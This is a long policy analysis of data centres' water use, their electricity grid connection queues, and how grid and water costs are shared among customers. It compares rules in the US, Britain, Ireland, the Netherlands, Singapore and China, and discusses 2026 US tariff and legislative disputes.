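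A strict limit on water pushes developers towards dry cooling, which raises the summer peak on the grid. Han and colleagues suggest planning the water and power systems together. A site with both evaporative and dry cooling could use evaporative cooling when the grid is short of power and dry cooling when the water system is under strain. This works less well in a heatwave that strains both systems at once, and the developer has to pay for two sets of equipment.

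Developers can also pay for new water infrastructure. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company agreed to spend $25 million on water and sewage improvements to secure about 2.4 million litres a day. Such spending helps where a town lacks a pump or a treatment plant, but it can't refill a depleted aquifer. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, wants publicly funded data centres to offset all the water they use on site, for example by helping other customers to save water. But savings made in winter or in another town don't free up local capacity on the hottest day.

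### Is data centre water use trivial?

Estimates of national water use differ in what they count. The first two rows come from the Water Foundation and the third from Han and colleagues. The figure for England comes from a study by the consultancy WRc, described in H2O Global News' *Data centre water use report calls for new reporting framework in England*. The last figure comes from Foxglove.

| Place and period | Billion litres a year | What the estimate covers |
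|---|---|---|
| United States, now | 64 to 72 | Water consumed on site |
| United States, 2023 | About 800 | Water consumed to generate the electricity |
| United States, 2030 | 230 to 420 | Water consumed on site, at 2024 efficiency |
| England, now | 1.9 | Water used on site |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | Nearly 10 | Drinking water supplied to about half of data centres |

The British figures differ too much for either to be a safe basis for planning. The American estimate for power stations works out at about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour that data centres used. An efficient gas plant typically consumes less than 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, so such estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Most of this water is not drinking water, and the power station may be far from the data centre, so the sum of direct and indirect use is a poor measure of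 the strain on any one town.

The indirect figure does help to test whether dry cooling saves water overall. If dry cooling saved 1 litre on site for each kilowatt-hour of computing but raised electricity use by 10 per cent, power stations would consume about 0.5 litres more at the national average, cancelling half the saving. With an efficient gas plant, most of the saving would remain.

Data centres generally account for a small share of a country's annual water use. In the United States, their direct consumption is now roughly 1 per cent of what all customers of public water systems consume. Crop irrigation accounts for 43 per cent of the country's water withdrawals. In Britain, the industry body Water UK estimates that data centres use 14 million litres a day at peak, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact. The 40 per cent of England's golf courses that extract their own water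 need about 24 million litres a day. Researchers interviewed for Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026) said that data centres were not responsible for Arizona's shortage of Colorado River water, though they found it hard to establish how much water each site uses.

The national share, now small, may grow. Han and colleagues project that data centres could account for 4 to 7 per cent of water consumed from US public systems in 2030, or about half that if the industry cuts its water use per kilowatt-hour by 10 per cent a year. They also estimate that data centres will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new peak capacity by then at 2024 efficiency, or 0.9 to 2.3 billion with those cuts. New York City's average supply is 3.8 billion litres a day.

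A data centre can strain a town's water supply even if data centres use little of the country's water overall. The Water Foundation reports that two-thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in areas that already had high water stress. A data centre planned in Virginia could use 30 times as much water as the host town's largest current customer, a drinks bottler. The county expects that expanding the supply to serve it would limit the water available for other development nearby. Local concern is therefore well founded in places with little spare water or capacity, but would be misplaced in a town with a large river, ample treatment works and a dry-cooled data centre.

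A consultancy report cited by Han and colleagues predicts that within five years water will matter more than power in choosing sites. That seems doubtful while dry cooling remains available, because a developer can usually use electricity in place of water for cooling, but the computers can't run without electricity. Project Blue, for example, continued after losing its city water. A water shortage is more likely to reduce the amount of computing at a data centre or lead its developer to request a bigger grid connection.

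## What have governments outside the United States done when grid capacity ran short?

Dry cooling saves water but needs more electricity, and the grids around several large cities have little to spare. Britain is sorting its queue for grid connections by readiness and giving some projects priority. Ireland and the Netherlands have restricted data centres in areas where the grid is congested, Singapore has had developers compete for a fixed amount of new data centre capacity, and China has built power lines ahead of demand.

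### How Britain's queue tripled in seven months

Between November 2024 and June 2025, the demand British projects had contracted to connect to the grid rose from 41 GW to 125 GW, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Peak demand in Great Britain the following winter was 45 GW. About 315 data centre projects accounted for 73 GW of the queue, and the 206 projects of 100 MW or more made up 93 per cent of that. Building them all would cost about £693 billion, or around 23 per cent of the UK's annual economic output.

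Ofgem has since raised its count to 75.8 GW across 373 projects (Campbell, 2026, *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*). Only 8.2 GW of that has a connection date by 2030. In long-term scenarios from NESO, the national system operator, data centres have 6 to 15 GW of connected capacity by 2050 (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*). The 75.8 GW queue is about five times the top of that range.

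As in Texas, a place in the queue is cheap, and Ofgem blames this for most of the growth. A company that sells land with planning permission and a grid connection can hold a portfolio of sites and make a good return by selling one.

An earlier reform, which ended connection in order of application, probably made this worse. Power stations and batteries must now show that they are ready and that they are needed under the national energy plan, and NESO has removed over 300 GW of excess projects from the main queue. Data centres only have to show they are ready. Between May 2024 and August 2025, the owners of at least 9 GW of battery projects changed their transmission requests to data centres. Some owners may have had real customers, but companies told Ofgem that the reform gave battery owners a financial reason to switch.

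### Filtering the queue with a fee

Ofgem and the government's new reform has three parts. Under "Curate", Ofgem tries to filter out projects that are unlikely to go ahead. Under "Plan", the government chooses strategic projects and gives them priority. Under "Connect", both look for ways to connect customers faster.

The main filter on the connection queue would be a commitment fee, which Ofgem proposed in July 2026 for data centres above 40 MW. A developer would have to provide security of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted a connection offer. It would get the security back when the site switched on, but lose it if the project left the queue.

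For the 300 MW example site, the security would be between £71 million and £214 million. A company that reserved 300 MW at each of five sites and built only one would lose at least £285 million, far more than under the fee that Texas considered and dropped. The cost to a serious developer would be much smaller. At the 8 per cent borrowing cost assumed earlier, holding the security for five years would add 1 to 3 per cent to the cost of the data centre.

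Ofgem also considered returning the security in stages, or starting with a small sum and raising it over time. Among the companies and groups it consulted, 31 and 36 favoured these designs respectively, while 18 favoured a single lump sum. Ofgem scored the three designs on four criteria, and the lump sum scored highest, with 16 points to 13 and 14. It led only because it was simpler to administer. All three designs scored a total of 11 on the other criteria, which measure how well each design deters weak projects and speeds up good ones.

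The choice between a lump sum and a rising fee matters because a lump sum has little effect after the developer has paid it. A company whose project is failing may stay in the queue and hope for a buyer, since it would lose the full amount by leaving. A rising fee would make it reconsider whether to stay at every payment.

Ofgem wants to deal with this through milestones. Developers would have to show they have a credible customer, have ordered the electrical equipment that takes longest to arrive, and have the money and skills to finish. Those that fail could lose their place. Developers that build data centres to rent out could struggle to pass the customer test, because large technology companies often want secure power before they sign a lease. Ofgem has proposed separate milestones for such projects. CMS, a law firm, still sees the rules moving in favour of larger and richer companies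 in its guide, *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026).

The fee and milestones would also apply to projects already in the queue. Developers who joined under the old terms have some reason to complain, but applying the rules only to new projects would leave the existing 75.8 GW in the queue.

Some evidence suggests that reordering a queue helps. Ofgem reports that the earlier reform has brought forward 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years. It expects a similar effect on data centres and other demand. It planned to decide on the fee and milestones later in 2026.

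The "Connect" measures could shorten the wait even if the queue had no speculators. Ofgem wants to let developers build more of their own high-voltage connections. At present, a developer can build a line and hand it over to the transmission company only if the line is two kilometres or shorter. Ofgem also wants to require grid companies to offer the earliest connection date they can, and may make them pay damages if they miss it. The government is considering whether data centres should have to accept some curtailment as a condition of connecting.

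### Priority for AI Growth Zones

The UK government has designated five AI Growth Zones, each able to support more than 500 MW of data centres. Developers there get planning support and electricity discounts, but the most valuable benefit may be an earlier grid connection. The industry group techUK says some projects wait up to eight years for one, according to WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026).

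In March 2026, the UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) proposed a public list of strategic projects. The list would include the zones, and could include electric vehicle charging hubs and factories that switch from fossil fuels to electricity. Grid companies could give these projects the capacity that others release, reserve future capacity for them, and put them first when engineers design each new batch of connections. The government also asked whether it should auction some capacity.

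HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on 28 October, attached conditions to this priority. A strategic data centre must cover the energy costs it creates, agree a plan to invest in the local area and report its energy and water use each year. New buildings should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means the whole site uses no more than 1.3 kWh for each kWh its computers use.

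In return, ministers will help strategic data centres take over other developers' contracts for grid connections before 2030, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a blog summary of the document. "Exceptionally strategic" projects may generate their own power, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection.

Transferring contracts could work faster than building new lines. The government estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, and it now has about 2 GW of data centres of all kinds, according to a House of Commons Library briefing from November 2026. Contracts with connection dates by 2030 total 8.2 GW, which would be more than enough if serious companies held all of them. But a developer with an early date will want a high price for it, so the policy may reward some of the speculation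 that Ofgem is trying to stop.

Kat Jones, a campaigner with Action to Protect Rural Scotland, told Alexander that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". It is voluntary, and a data centre that ignores it loses only its chance of priority. That could still be a strong incentive, since opening a year earlier may be worth over a billion dollars in sales to a 100 MW site. The bigger weakness is that the government has not yet defined "strategic". Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* warn that the uncertainty could complicate investment decisions. A company is unlikely to redesign a building if it may still not qualify for priority.

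NESO's head, Fintan Slye, has suggested a simpler test based on location. Scotland's wind farms often produce more electricity than the lines to England can carry, and NESO then pays some of the farms to stop generating. Slye told an industry conference that a big data centre in Scotland would help the system. It could use some of the surplus wind power, although it would still need another supply on calm days.

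### Do data centres push out new homes?

The Home Builders Federation, a trade group, objects that the government's proposed priority list leaves out housing. It warns that this could amount to a "moratorium" on new homes where the grid is already full (CMS, *Grid Crunch*, 2026).

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the reforms by saying that data centres depend on access to the grid and that AI could make Britain wealthier and fairer, but this does not answer the builders. The government gives a better reply in its consultation, where it says that removing speculative projects will help all viable customers, including those who are not on the list. That is true of capacity held by data centres that nobody will build, but when a viable data centre and a housing estate need the same substation, putting one first delays the other.

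In 2022 the west London councils of Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow learned that no grid connections were available for the foreseeable future, according to Kobie (2026). By November, 19 developments with about 5,300 homes were waiting to connect. Grid companies and officials then found short-term fixes, and over 12,000 new homes had connected by early 2025, UK Property Forums reports. The London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025) still names growing electricity demand, including from data centres, as a key factor in housing delays across the city.

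Homes need little power compared with data centres. If each of the 5,300 homes added 4 kilowatts to peak demand, a generous allowance for electric heating and car charging, they would need about 21 MW, or 7 per cent of what the 300 MW example site would draw. Grid companies could therefore reserve enough capacity for housing with little effect on the supply to data centres, as long as the local wires could deliver it. The government could remove much of the conflict by adding such a reserve to its priority rules.

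### Ireland's pause around Dublin

Ireland's grid is small and has only limited links to its neighbours, and most of the country's data centres are around Dublin. In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities told grid companies to judge new data centre applicants by their location, their ability to generate power and their willingness to cut demand. EirGrid, which runs the transmission system, then indicated that it would not offer new connections around Dublin until about 2028, though there was never a formal national ban.

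Existing data centres kept growing despite the pause, because many had contracts for more power than they were using. Their share of Ireland's electricity rose from around 15 per cent in 2021 to 23 per cent in 2025, according to Alexander. Their annual consumption rose from about 4 TWh in 2021 to 7 TWh in 2024. Ireland also had to arrange several hundred megawatts of temporary emergency generation, partly because companies had failed to deliver power stations they had promised. The pause probably kept the shortage from getting worse, but it did little to end it.

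Some developers turned to "islanded" data centres, which run on their own gas turbines without a grid connection. This eased demand on the electricity grid but put more strain on the gas network. Paul Murphy, a member of parliament who opposes the expansion, told Alexander that the regulator now proposes cheaper gas for data centres that agree to have their supply cut off at busy times. Murphy expects them to burn diesel then, which would be worse for the climate.

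Renewable sources supplied about 30 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2017 and about 40 per cent in 2023. Data centres took up much of the extra renewable output, and the share would have risen faster without them. Murphy's further claim, that they absorbed all of it and left Ireland no closer to a clean grid, goes too far.

The regulator replaced the effective pause with a permanent policy in December 2025. A large new data centre must now provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the full demand it requests. This equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market, so it can help supply other customers when power is short. After a six-year grace period, the data centre must also meet at least 80 per cent of its annual demand with additional renewable power generated in Ireland.

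The 300 MW example site would need at least 300 MW of gas turbines, batteries or other equipment that can run on request. If it ran at full power all year, it would also need about 2.1 TWh of renewable electricity. Irish wind farms produce on average about 28 per cent of their maximum output, so supplying this electricity would take roughly 850 MW of new wind farms. A large technology company might be able to afford this, but it would have to wait for turbines and planning permission like any other buyer.

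It is hard to say how much investment Ireland lost. Google planned another data centre in Dublin, but the local council refused it in August 2024, partly because the grid lacked capacity. Industry groups say other projects went abroad, but companies rarely announce the sites they decide against. The new policy is only a year old, which is too little time for a data centre to apply under it, buy its turbines and open.

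### Local limits in the Netherlands

Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres in July 2019. A year later Amsterdam ended its pause but limited growth to 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 MW) by 2030 and confined that growth to certain districts. The Dutch government has since restricted data centres with more than 70 MW on over 10 hectares to two areas in the north of the country.

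These rules gave councils more control over land and helped push out large projects. Meta dropped its plan for a very large data centre at Zeewolde in 2022, after opposition in the national parliament. But the rules did not clear the Dutch queue for grid connections. By 2025 more than 10,000 businesses and institutions were waiting for new or larger connections. Data centres, factories, heat pumps and car chargers all contributed to the congestion.

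Since 2024 the Dutch regulator has let grid companies put some projects ahead of earlier applicants. Projects that relieve congestion, such as some batteries, come first, followed by security services and then basic needs such as housing, schools and drinking water. Ordinary data centres get no priority. The British government, by contrast, wants to move AI data centres up the queue. Neither ranking creates capacity, though a battery that charges when demand on the lines is low can free some for other customers. Denmark has gone further than the Netherlands and is pushing data centres to the back of its queue, according to Alexander.

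### Singapore's contest for capacity

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. The country has little land and few sources of renewable energy, and data centres used about 7 per cent of its electricity in 2020. The government ended the pause in 2022 by inviting operators to compete for about 60 MW of new capacity.

Singapore required applicants to reach a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better and the highest level of its environmental certificate for data centres. Officials also judged what each project would add to the economy and to the country's position as a regional hub. They received more than 20 proposals, and in July 2023 they provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four winners: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance.

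An efficiency condition lets the same grid capacity support more computers. A 30 MW connection supports about 19 MW of computers at a power usage effectiveness of 1.6 and 23 MW at 1.3. Singapore's contest also avoided a long queue, because every applicant competed for the same announced amount of capacity. But officials had to compare economic promises that are hard to check. An auction would have been more transparent and would have raised some money for the grid.

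The awards for the whole country totalled about a quarter of the 300 MW example site, far below demand. Much of the growth went across the border to Johor in Malaysia, where the industry grew from almost nothing in 2021 to several hundred megawatts by 2025. Singapore protected its own grid, but Johor's power stations and waterworks had to supply the new data centres. In December 2025 Singapore opened a second contest for at least 200 MW, with a stricter efficiency limit of 1.25 and a requirement that at least half of the power come from green sources.

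### Building ahead in China

China has tried to move data centres to places where electricity is plentiful instead of rationing connections near its big cities. Under its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" policy, which began in 2022, the government chose eight national computing hubs. Several are in inland regions such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, which have cheap land and plenty of wind, solar, coal or hydroelectric power. Work that doesn't need an instant response, such as training AI models or storing data, can run there for customers in the east.

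The Chinese state also plans long power lines years ahead, without waiting for each customer to sign a contract. One of its ultra-high-voltage lines can carry about 8 GW, enough for 26 data centres the size of the example site. State-owned grid companies can borrow cheaply, and local landowners and courts have much less power to stop a line than in the United States. Some of China's speed therefore comes from weaker protection for people along the route, and a democratic government could not match that part just by improving its procedures.

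Building ahead has also led to waste. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported local accounts that up to 80 per cent of China's new computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced companies had rushed to build data centres without finding customers, and many sites were badly designed for current AI work or too far from users who needed quick replies. Those reports are almost two years old, and demand for computing has grown quickly since.

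Building a data centre that goes unused is a worse mistake than building a power line that goes unused. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, while a power line lasts for decades and can supply factories or homes if the data centres are never built. China's experience therefore supports expanding the grid ahead of demand more than building data centres before they have customers.

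### The European Commission's proposals

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed faster permits for electricity grids across the European Union. National authorities would face deadlines, and at some stages their failure to reply would count as approval. The Commission also advised grid companies to stop connecting customers strictly in order of application and to favour projects that are ready. The advice could have an effect sooner than the permit rules, which need the agreement of member states and the European Parliament.

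The Commission also wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Its planned Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to simplify permits for data centres that use energy and water efficiently. Faster building approval would add little capacity in Dublin or Amsterdam unless the grid grew as well.

### What each rule gained and displaced

The same country can use several of these rules at once, as Britain does.

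| Rule | Example | What it gained | What it displaced or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Britain's old queue | Hard for officials or lobbyists to manipulate | Ready projects waited behind speculative ones |
| Readiness | Britain's reformed queue | 7.8 GW of projects moved forward by six years on average | Harder entry for small developers; some battery projects became data centres |
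| Public priority | AI Growth Zones; Dutch priority for basic needs | Earlier connections for chosen projects | Later connections for other customers |
| Contest | Singapore | About 80 MW for efficient projects, without a long queue | Growth moved to Malaysia |
| Pause | Dublin, Amsterdam, Singapore before 2022 | Time to write new rules | Gas-powered sites in Ireland; projects moved elsewhere |
| Building ahead | China | Power available before customers arrive | Risk of stranded assets |

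Readiness rules appear to be the best first step, because they take capacity mainly from projects that would not have used it. If the ready projects alone need more power than the grid can carry, a government must also choose between customers. A contest with published criteria makes that choice easier to check than a list drawn up by ministers. A pause can be useful for a year or two while officials write these rules, but Dublin's lasted about four years.

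The comparison cannot prove that any of these rules caused the results. Governments adopted the strictest rules where the shortage was already worst, so a pause will tend to look harmful even if it helped. The AI boom also began in late 2022, partway through several of these experiments, and would have increased demand under any rule. The countries are hard to compare because Singapore is a single city, while China can move work between provinces thousands of kilometres apart. National figures also miss displacement across borders. Singapore's figures exclude the power stations that serve Johor, which makes its policy look more successful.

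Britain's commitment fee could provide better evidence, because it would apply only above 40 MW. Researchers could compare how many projects just above and just below that size leave the queue once the fee begins. They would have to check whether developers had cut their requests to just below 40 MW to avoid the fee.

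## Who pays for the new grid and water works?

Under Ofgem's proposal, a British developer would get its security back once its data centre switched on, so the security would shorten the queue but wouldn't pay for new lines. Those are usually paid for through electricity bills over several decades.

### How a utility turns investment into bills

A US utility raises money from lenders and shareholders, builds a line or a power station, and recovers the cost from its customers. State regulators let it charge enough each year to cover its running costs, the gradual repayment of what it spent (depreciation), and a return on the money it has not yet recovered (the rate base). A $40 million substation with a life of 40 years adds $1 million a year in depreciation. If regulators allow a return of 8 per cent, customers pay another $3.2 million in the first year, and less each year after that.

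Regulators then divide the total among classes of customer, such as households and factories, according to what each class costs to serve. This follows the principle of cost causation, that whoever causes a cost should pay it. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, warns that costs are hard to assign to data centres in particular, because grids, markets and rules differ so much from place to place.

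### When a new data centre lowers other bills

Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so a new customer can lower the average rate by sharing it. Powell (2026), in a presentation for an Energy Department review, sets this out as a formula:

Average rate = (existing costs + costs added by the data centre) ÷ (existing sales + sales to the data centre)

Suppose a utility sells 20 TWh a year at a total cost of $2 billion, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 300 MW example site adds 2.6 TWh of annual sales and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, since large customers usually pay less than households. All the prices and costs are invented.

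| What the utility must add | Extra cost a year | Average rate | Rate for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little, because it has spare capacity | $130 million | 9.4 cents | 9.6 cents |
| Some upgrades | $240 million | 9.9 cents | 10.2 cents |
| A power station and long lines | $390 million | 10.6 cents | 10.9 cents |

In the middle row, the average rate falls while everyone else's bill goes up. Studies of average rates can therefore miss a subsidy to data centres.

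Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports a similar pattern. California and New York had the largest price increases even though demand there fell. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) says bills were also rising for reasons unrelated to data centres, such as the cost of protecting the grid from extreme weather.

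But part of the pattern may arise because companies prefer to build where power is cheap and plentiful. Most of the period also came before the largest AI sites opened, when many utilities still had spare capacity. Even the developer CloudHQ accepts, in a memo it published, that rates can rise if the new equipment is expensive compared with the existing system, or if the utility has to pay for it before the demand arrives.

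### Why capacity costs rose in PJM

In PJM's auctions for future generating capacity, every winning power station gets the same price. When supply is tight, a little extra demand therefore raises the price of all the capacity customers were already buying. Buying 100 GW at $100 per megawatt-day costs about $3.7 billion for the year. If 3 GW of new demand pushes the price to $200, the bill rises to about $7.5 billion, of which the new customers pay only 3 per cent.

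Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated recent auctions without existing or forecast data centre load. It estimated that this load added $7.3 billion to the cost of the July 2025 auction. Energy Central's *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?* reports the same figure.

| Auction held | Total cost | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
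| July 2025 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| December 2025 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |

Data centres account for $23.1 billion of the three auctions' cost, or 49 per cent. They pay some of that themselves, so it isn't all a transfer from households. A price cap also held down the later figures. E3 names changes to the market's design and power station closures as other causes. PJM has recently cut its demand forecasts, so customers may have paid for some data centres that nobody will build.

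The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $333 for the year that begins in June 2027. A home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $30 a month instead of less than $3, if its supplier passes on the full price. Customers of utilities that own their power stations are better protected.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Load growth lowers bills where a utility has spare capacity and charges new customers at least what it costs to serve them. It raises bills where supply is short and everyone pays the market price. A large-load tariff, which sets special terms for very large customers, does little to prevent those increases, because the auction price affects every bill in the region. New power stations, or data centres that cut their demand at the peak, would do more.

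### Why shared lines are hard to charge for

A substation that serves one data centre is easy to charge for, but a line that many customers use is not. In the earlier example of five developers, a $150 million line added 500 MW of capacity. If a 300 MW data centre made that line necessary, regulators could defend at least three different bills:

- $150 million, because nobody would have built the line without the data centre.
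- $90 million, because the site uses three-fifths of the new capacity.
- $4.5 million, because the site accounts for 3 per cent of demand on a 10,000 MW grid and the line makes the whole grid more reliable.

PJM's rules come close to the last of these for its largest lines. Customers across the region pay half the cost in proportion to their peak demand. The zones that use the line most, according to PJM's models, pay the other half, but each zone spreads its share over all its customers.

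All electricity customers can end up paying even for equipment that serves only data centres. *Connection Costs*, a brief from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, found more than $4 billion of such connection costs in the PJM region. Some of the data centres may have repaid part of this under private contracts, so the figure is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of exactly how much households lost.

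Those private contracts make the subsidy hard to measure. Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark* estimates that customers in Mississippi had paid about $38 million by March 2026 for investments related to data centres. But the contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the data centres contributed.

Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) identifies another way costs shift to other customers. Many utilities set a customer's share of transmission costs by how much power it draws in a few peak hours. If the 300 MW site runs half its computers on batteries in those hours, it halves its share of the bill for existing lines, and the utility collects the difference from everyone else. The same cut can save all customers money if it avoids the need for a new line, so a good tariff would reward the cut when the utility plans new lines but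 still charge the site for existing ones.

### Minimum payments, contracts and exit fees

Large-load tariffs deal mainly with customers that reserve a lot of power and then use little of it or leave early. A customer that reserves 100 MW at $5 per kilowatt-month owes $6 million a year if it uses the full amount. If it draws only 40 MW and pays only for what it uses, the utility collects $2.4 million, although the utility built for 100 MW. With a minimum payment of 85 per cent of the full charge, the customer owes $5.1 million.

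The other terms are meant to ensure that the utility can collect the money. A 12-year contract commits the customer to $61.2 million in minimum payments. Collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, protects the utility if the customer goes bankrupt. A customer that ends the contract early pays an exit fee, which would be $15.3 million if set at three years of minimum payments.

E3 counts at least 38 new large-load tariffs since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. The two below come from states with many data centres.

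| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion Energy Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2025 | January 2027 |
| Customers | New data centres above 25 MW | New customers of 25 MW or more with steady demand |
| Contract | Up to 12 years, including up to 4 years of growth | 14 years |
| Minimum payment for lines | 85 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Minimum payment for power stations | None | 60 per cent |

AEP Ohio has no minimum charge for power stations because its customers buy their electricity from competing suppliers. Dominion owns power stations, so it could lose more if a customer uses less power than it reserved. At an assumed $10 per kilowatt-month for generation, a Dominion customer that reserved 100 MW and used 40 MW would pay $7.2 million a year towards the $12 million annual cost of the capacity it reserved. The lower minimum for generation makes some sense, because a power station can sell its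 spare output to other customers, while a substation outside an empty data centre has no other use.

Oregon's regulators have gone further in separating data centres from other customers. In May 2026 they ordered Portland General Electric to put data centres above 20 MW in a separate customer class, according to Energy Storage Wire's *FERC Complaint Asks Federal Regulators to Reallocate PJM Transmission Costs*. The utility can't then charge households for costs that regulators assign to that class.

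A minimum payment based on the average price of transmission gives developers no reason to choose a site that needs less expensive grid upgrades, as Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG pointed out on Twitter, according to Energy Central. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, had proposed that large customers guarantee ten years of transmission charges on their maximum load. At $5 per kilowatt-month, the 300 MW site would guarantee $180 million whether its connection needed $10 million of upgrades or $400 million. A charge based on the actual upgrade would encourage the developer to choose a cheaper location, as long as the utility published the likely cost before the developer bought the land.

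### The disputes of 2026

On 7 May 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), a state agency that represents utility customers, filed a complaint against PJM at FERC. The office argues that PJM's method of dividing transmission costs makes Maryland customers pay for lines that data centres elsewhere need. It wants data centres to pay 100 per cent of the upfront cost of network upgrades, "with appropriate crediting", and to pay for their continuing use of the system.

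If PJM used credits to refund the whole upfront payment over time, as grid companies often do for power stations, the data centre would in effect be making a loan. Other customers would be protected if the data centre closed early, but they would eventually pay for the line. *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the state's legislators supported the complaint in June.

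FERC's June orders to the six regional operators did not settle who pays for network upgrades. In July, consumer advocates from five states told FERC that its order to PJM failed to address this (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC did ask the operators how customers will commit money to the upgrades they need. But a deposit protects other customers only until the site opens, and the advocates are worried about the decades of bills after that.

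The Energy Department addressed the cost of power stations in an October filing at FERC. In *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, Howland (2026) calls the filing rare. The department wants a way to track continuously whether each large project opens, shrinks, runs late or is cancelled. If PJM buys 300 MW of new capacity for a data centre that then drops out, PJM could bill that developer. This would work only if the developer had already signed a contract to pay, since PJM can't easily collect from a company that was never its customer.

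Technology companies that signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House announced on 4 March 2026, have also promised to fund all the new generation their data centres need and to pay the full cost of grid upgrades. According to Mondaq's *The new political economy of data center power*, they agreed to negotiate their own rates with utilities and to accept minimum payments. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that compliance may suffer because the pledge is voluntary. The pledge also can't stop auction prices from rising in the years before the promised power stations open.

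In September the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill would require states to consider a standard that makes data centres of 100 MW or more pay the full cost of the electricity upgrades they need (Duyshart, *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*). States could reject the standard after considering it, and those with similar policies could be exempt (E&E News, *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

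Senator Heinrich blocked the bill in the Senate because he thought it too weak (CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026)). Others objected to its scope. The bill originally covered any project above 100 MW, but a House committee narrowed it to data centres. Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) argues for the wider version. The principle that customers should pay the costs they cause supports this, since a 150 MW steelworks needs the same lines as a 150 MW data centre. Congress may have singled out data centres for practical reasons, since they are causing most of the new demand, but a threshold in megawatts would already have covered the large ones.

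### What BAAJA makes data centres pay

BAAJA goes further than the House bill because it orders FERC to act. Its sponsors say data centres must pay "all of their associated transmission costs" (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026)). That amount depends on an old dispute about transmission prices.

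Since 1994, FERC has generally let a transmission owner charge a customer a share of the whole network's average cost or the cost of the expansion that customer needs, whichever is higher, but not both. Customers such as data centres have mostly paid the share of average cost. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Harvard initiative, argues in Utility Dive that the policy wrongly treats the two charges as "two measures of a single cost". A data centre uses the existing network and also needs new equipment, so he thinks it should pay for both.

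The table applies each method to the 300 MW site, assuming a network charge of $5 per kilowatt-month, or $18 million a year, and an annual cost equal to 10 per cent of the upgrade's price.

| Upgrade | Method | Data centre pays a year | Effect on other customers' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Average charge, or the higher of the two | $18 million | $3 million lower |
| $150 million | Both | $33 million | $18 million lower |
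| $300 million | Average charge only | $18 million | $12 million higher |
| $300 million | The higher of the two | $30 million | No change |
| $300 million | Both | $48 million | $18 million lower |

Other customers lose only when a data centre pays the average price for the network and the upgrade it needs costs more than that. Charging the data centre the average price or the cost of the upgrade, whichever is higher, would be enough to protect them. Charging both makes them better off than if the data centre had never come. That is more than the principle of cost causation strictly requires, but it is fair to ask a new customer to help pay for a network it relies on.

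BAAJA seems to point towards charging both, though FERC still has to write the rule. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, write that utilities will have to charge data centres more for transmission and use the extra money to reduce other customers' charges. Evergreen Action, a climate group that supported the bill, says in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that data centres will pay their full share "and then some".

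Goggin and colleagues, of the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centres under the law, $35 billion more than the $20 billion data centres might pay under the current pricing policy. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that the $55 billion covers the next decade. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work by Goggin and colleagues.

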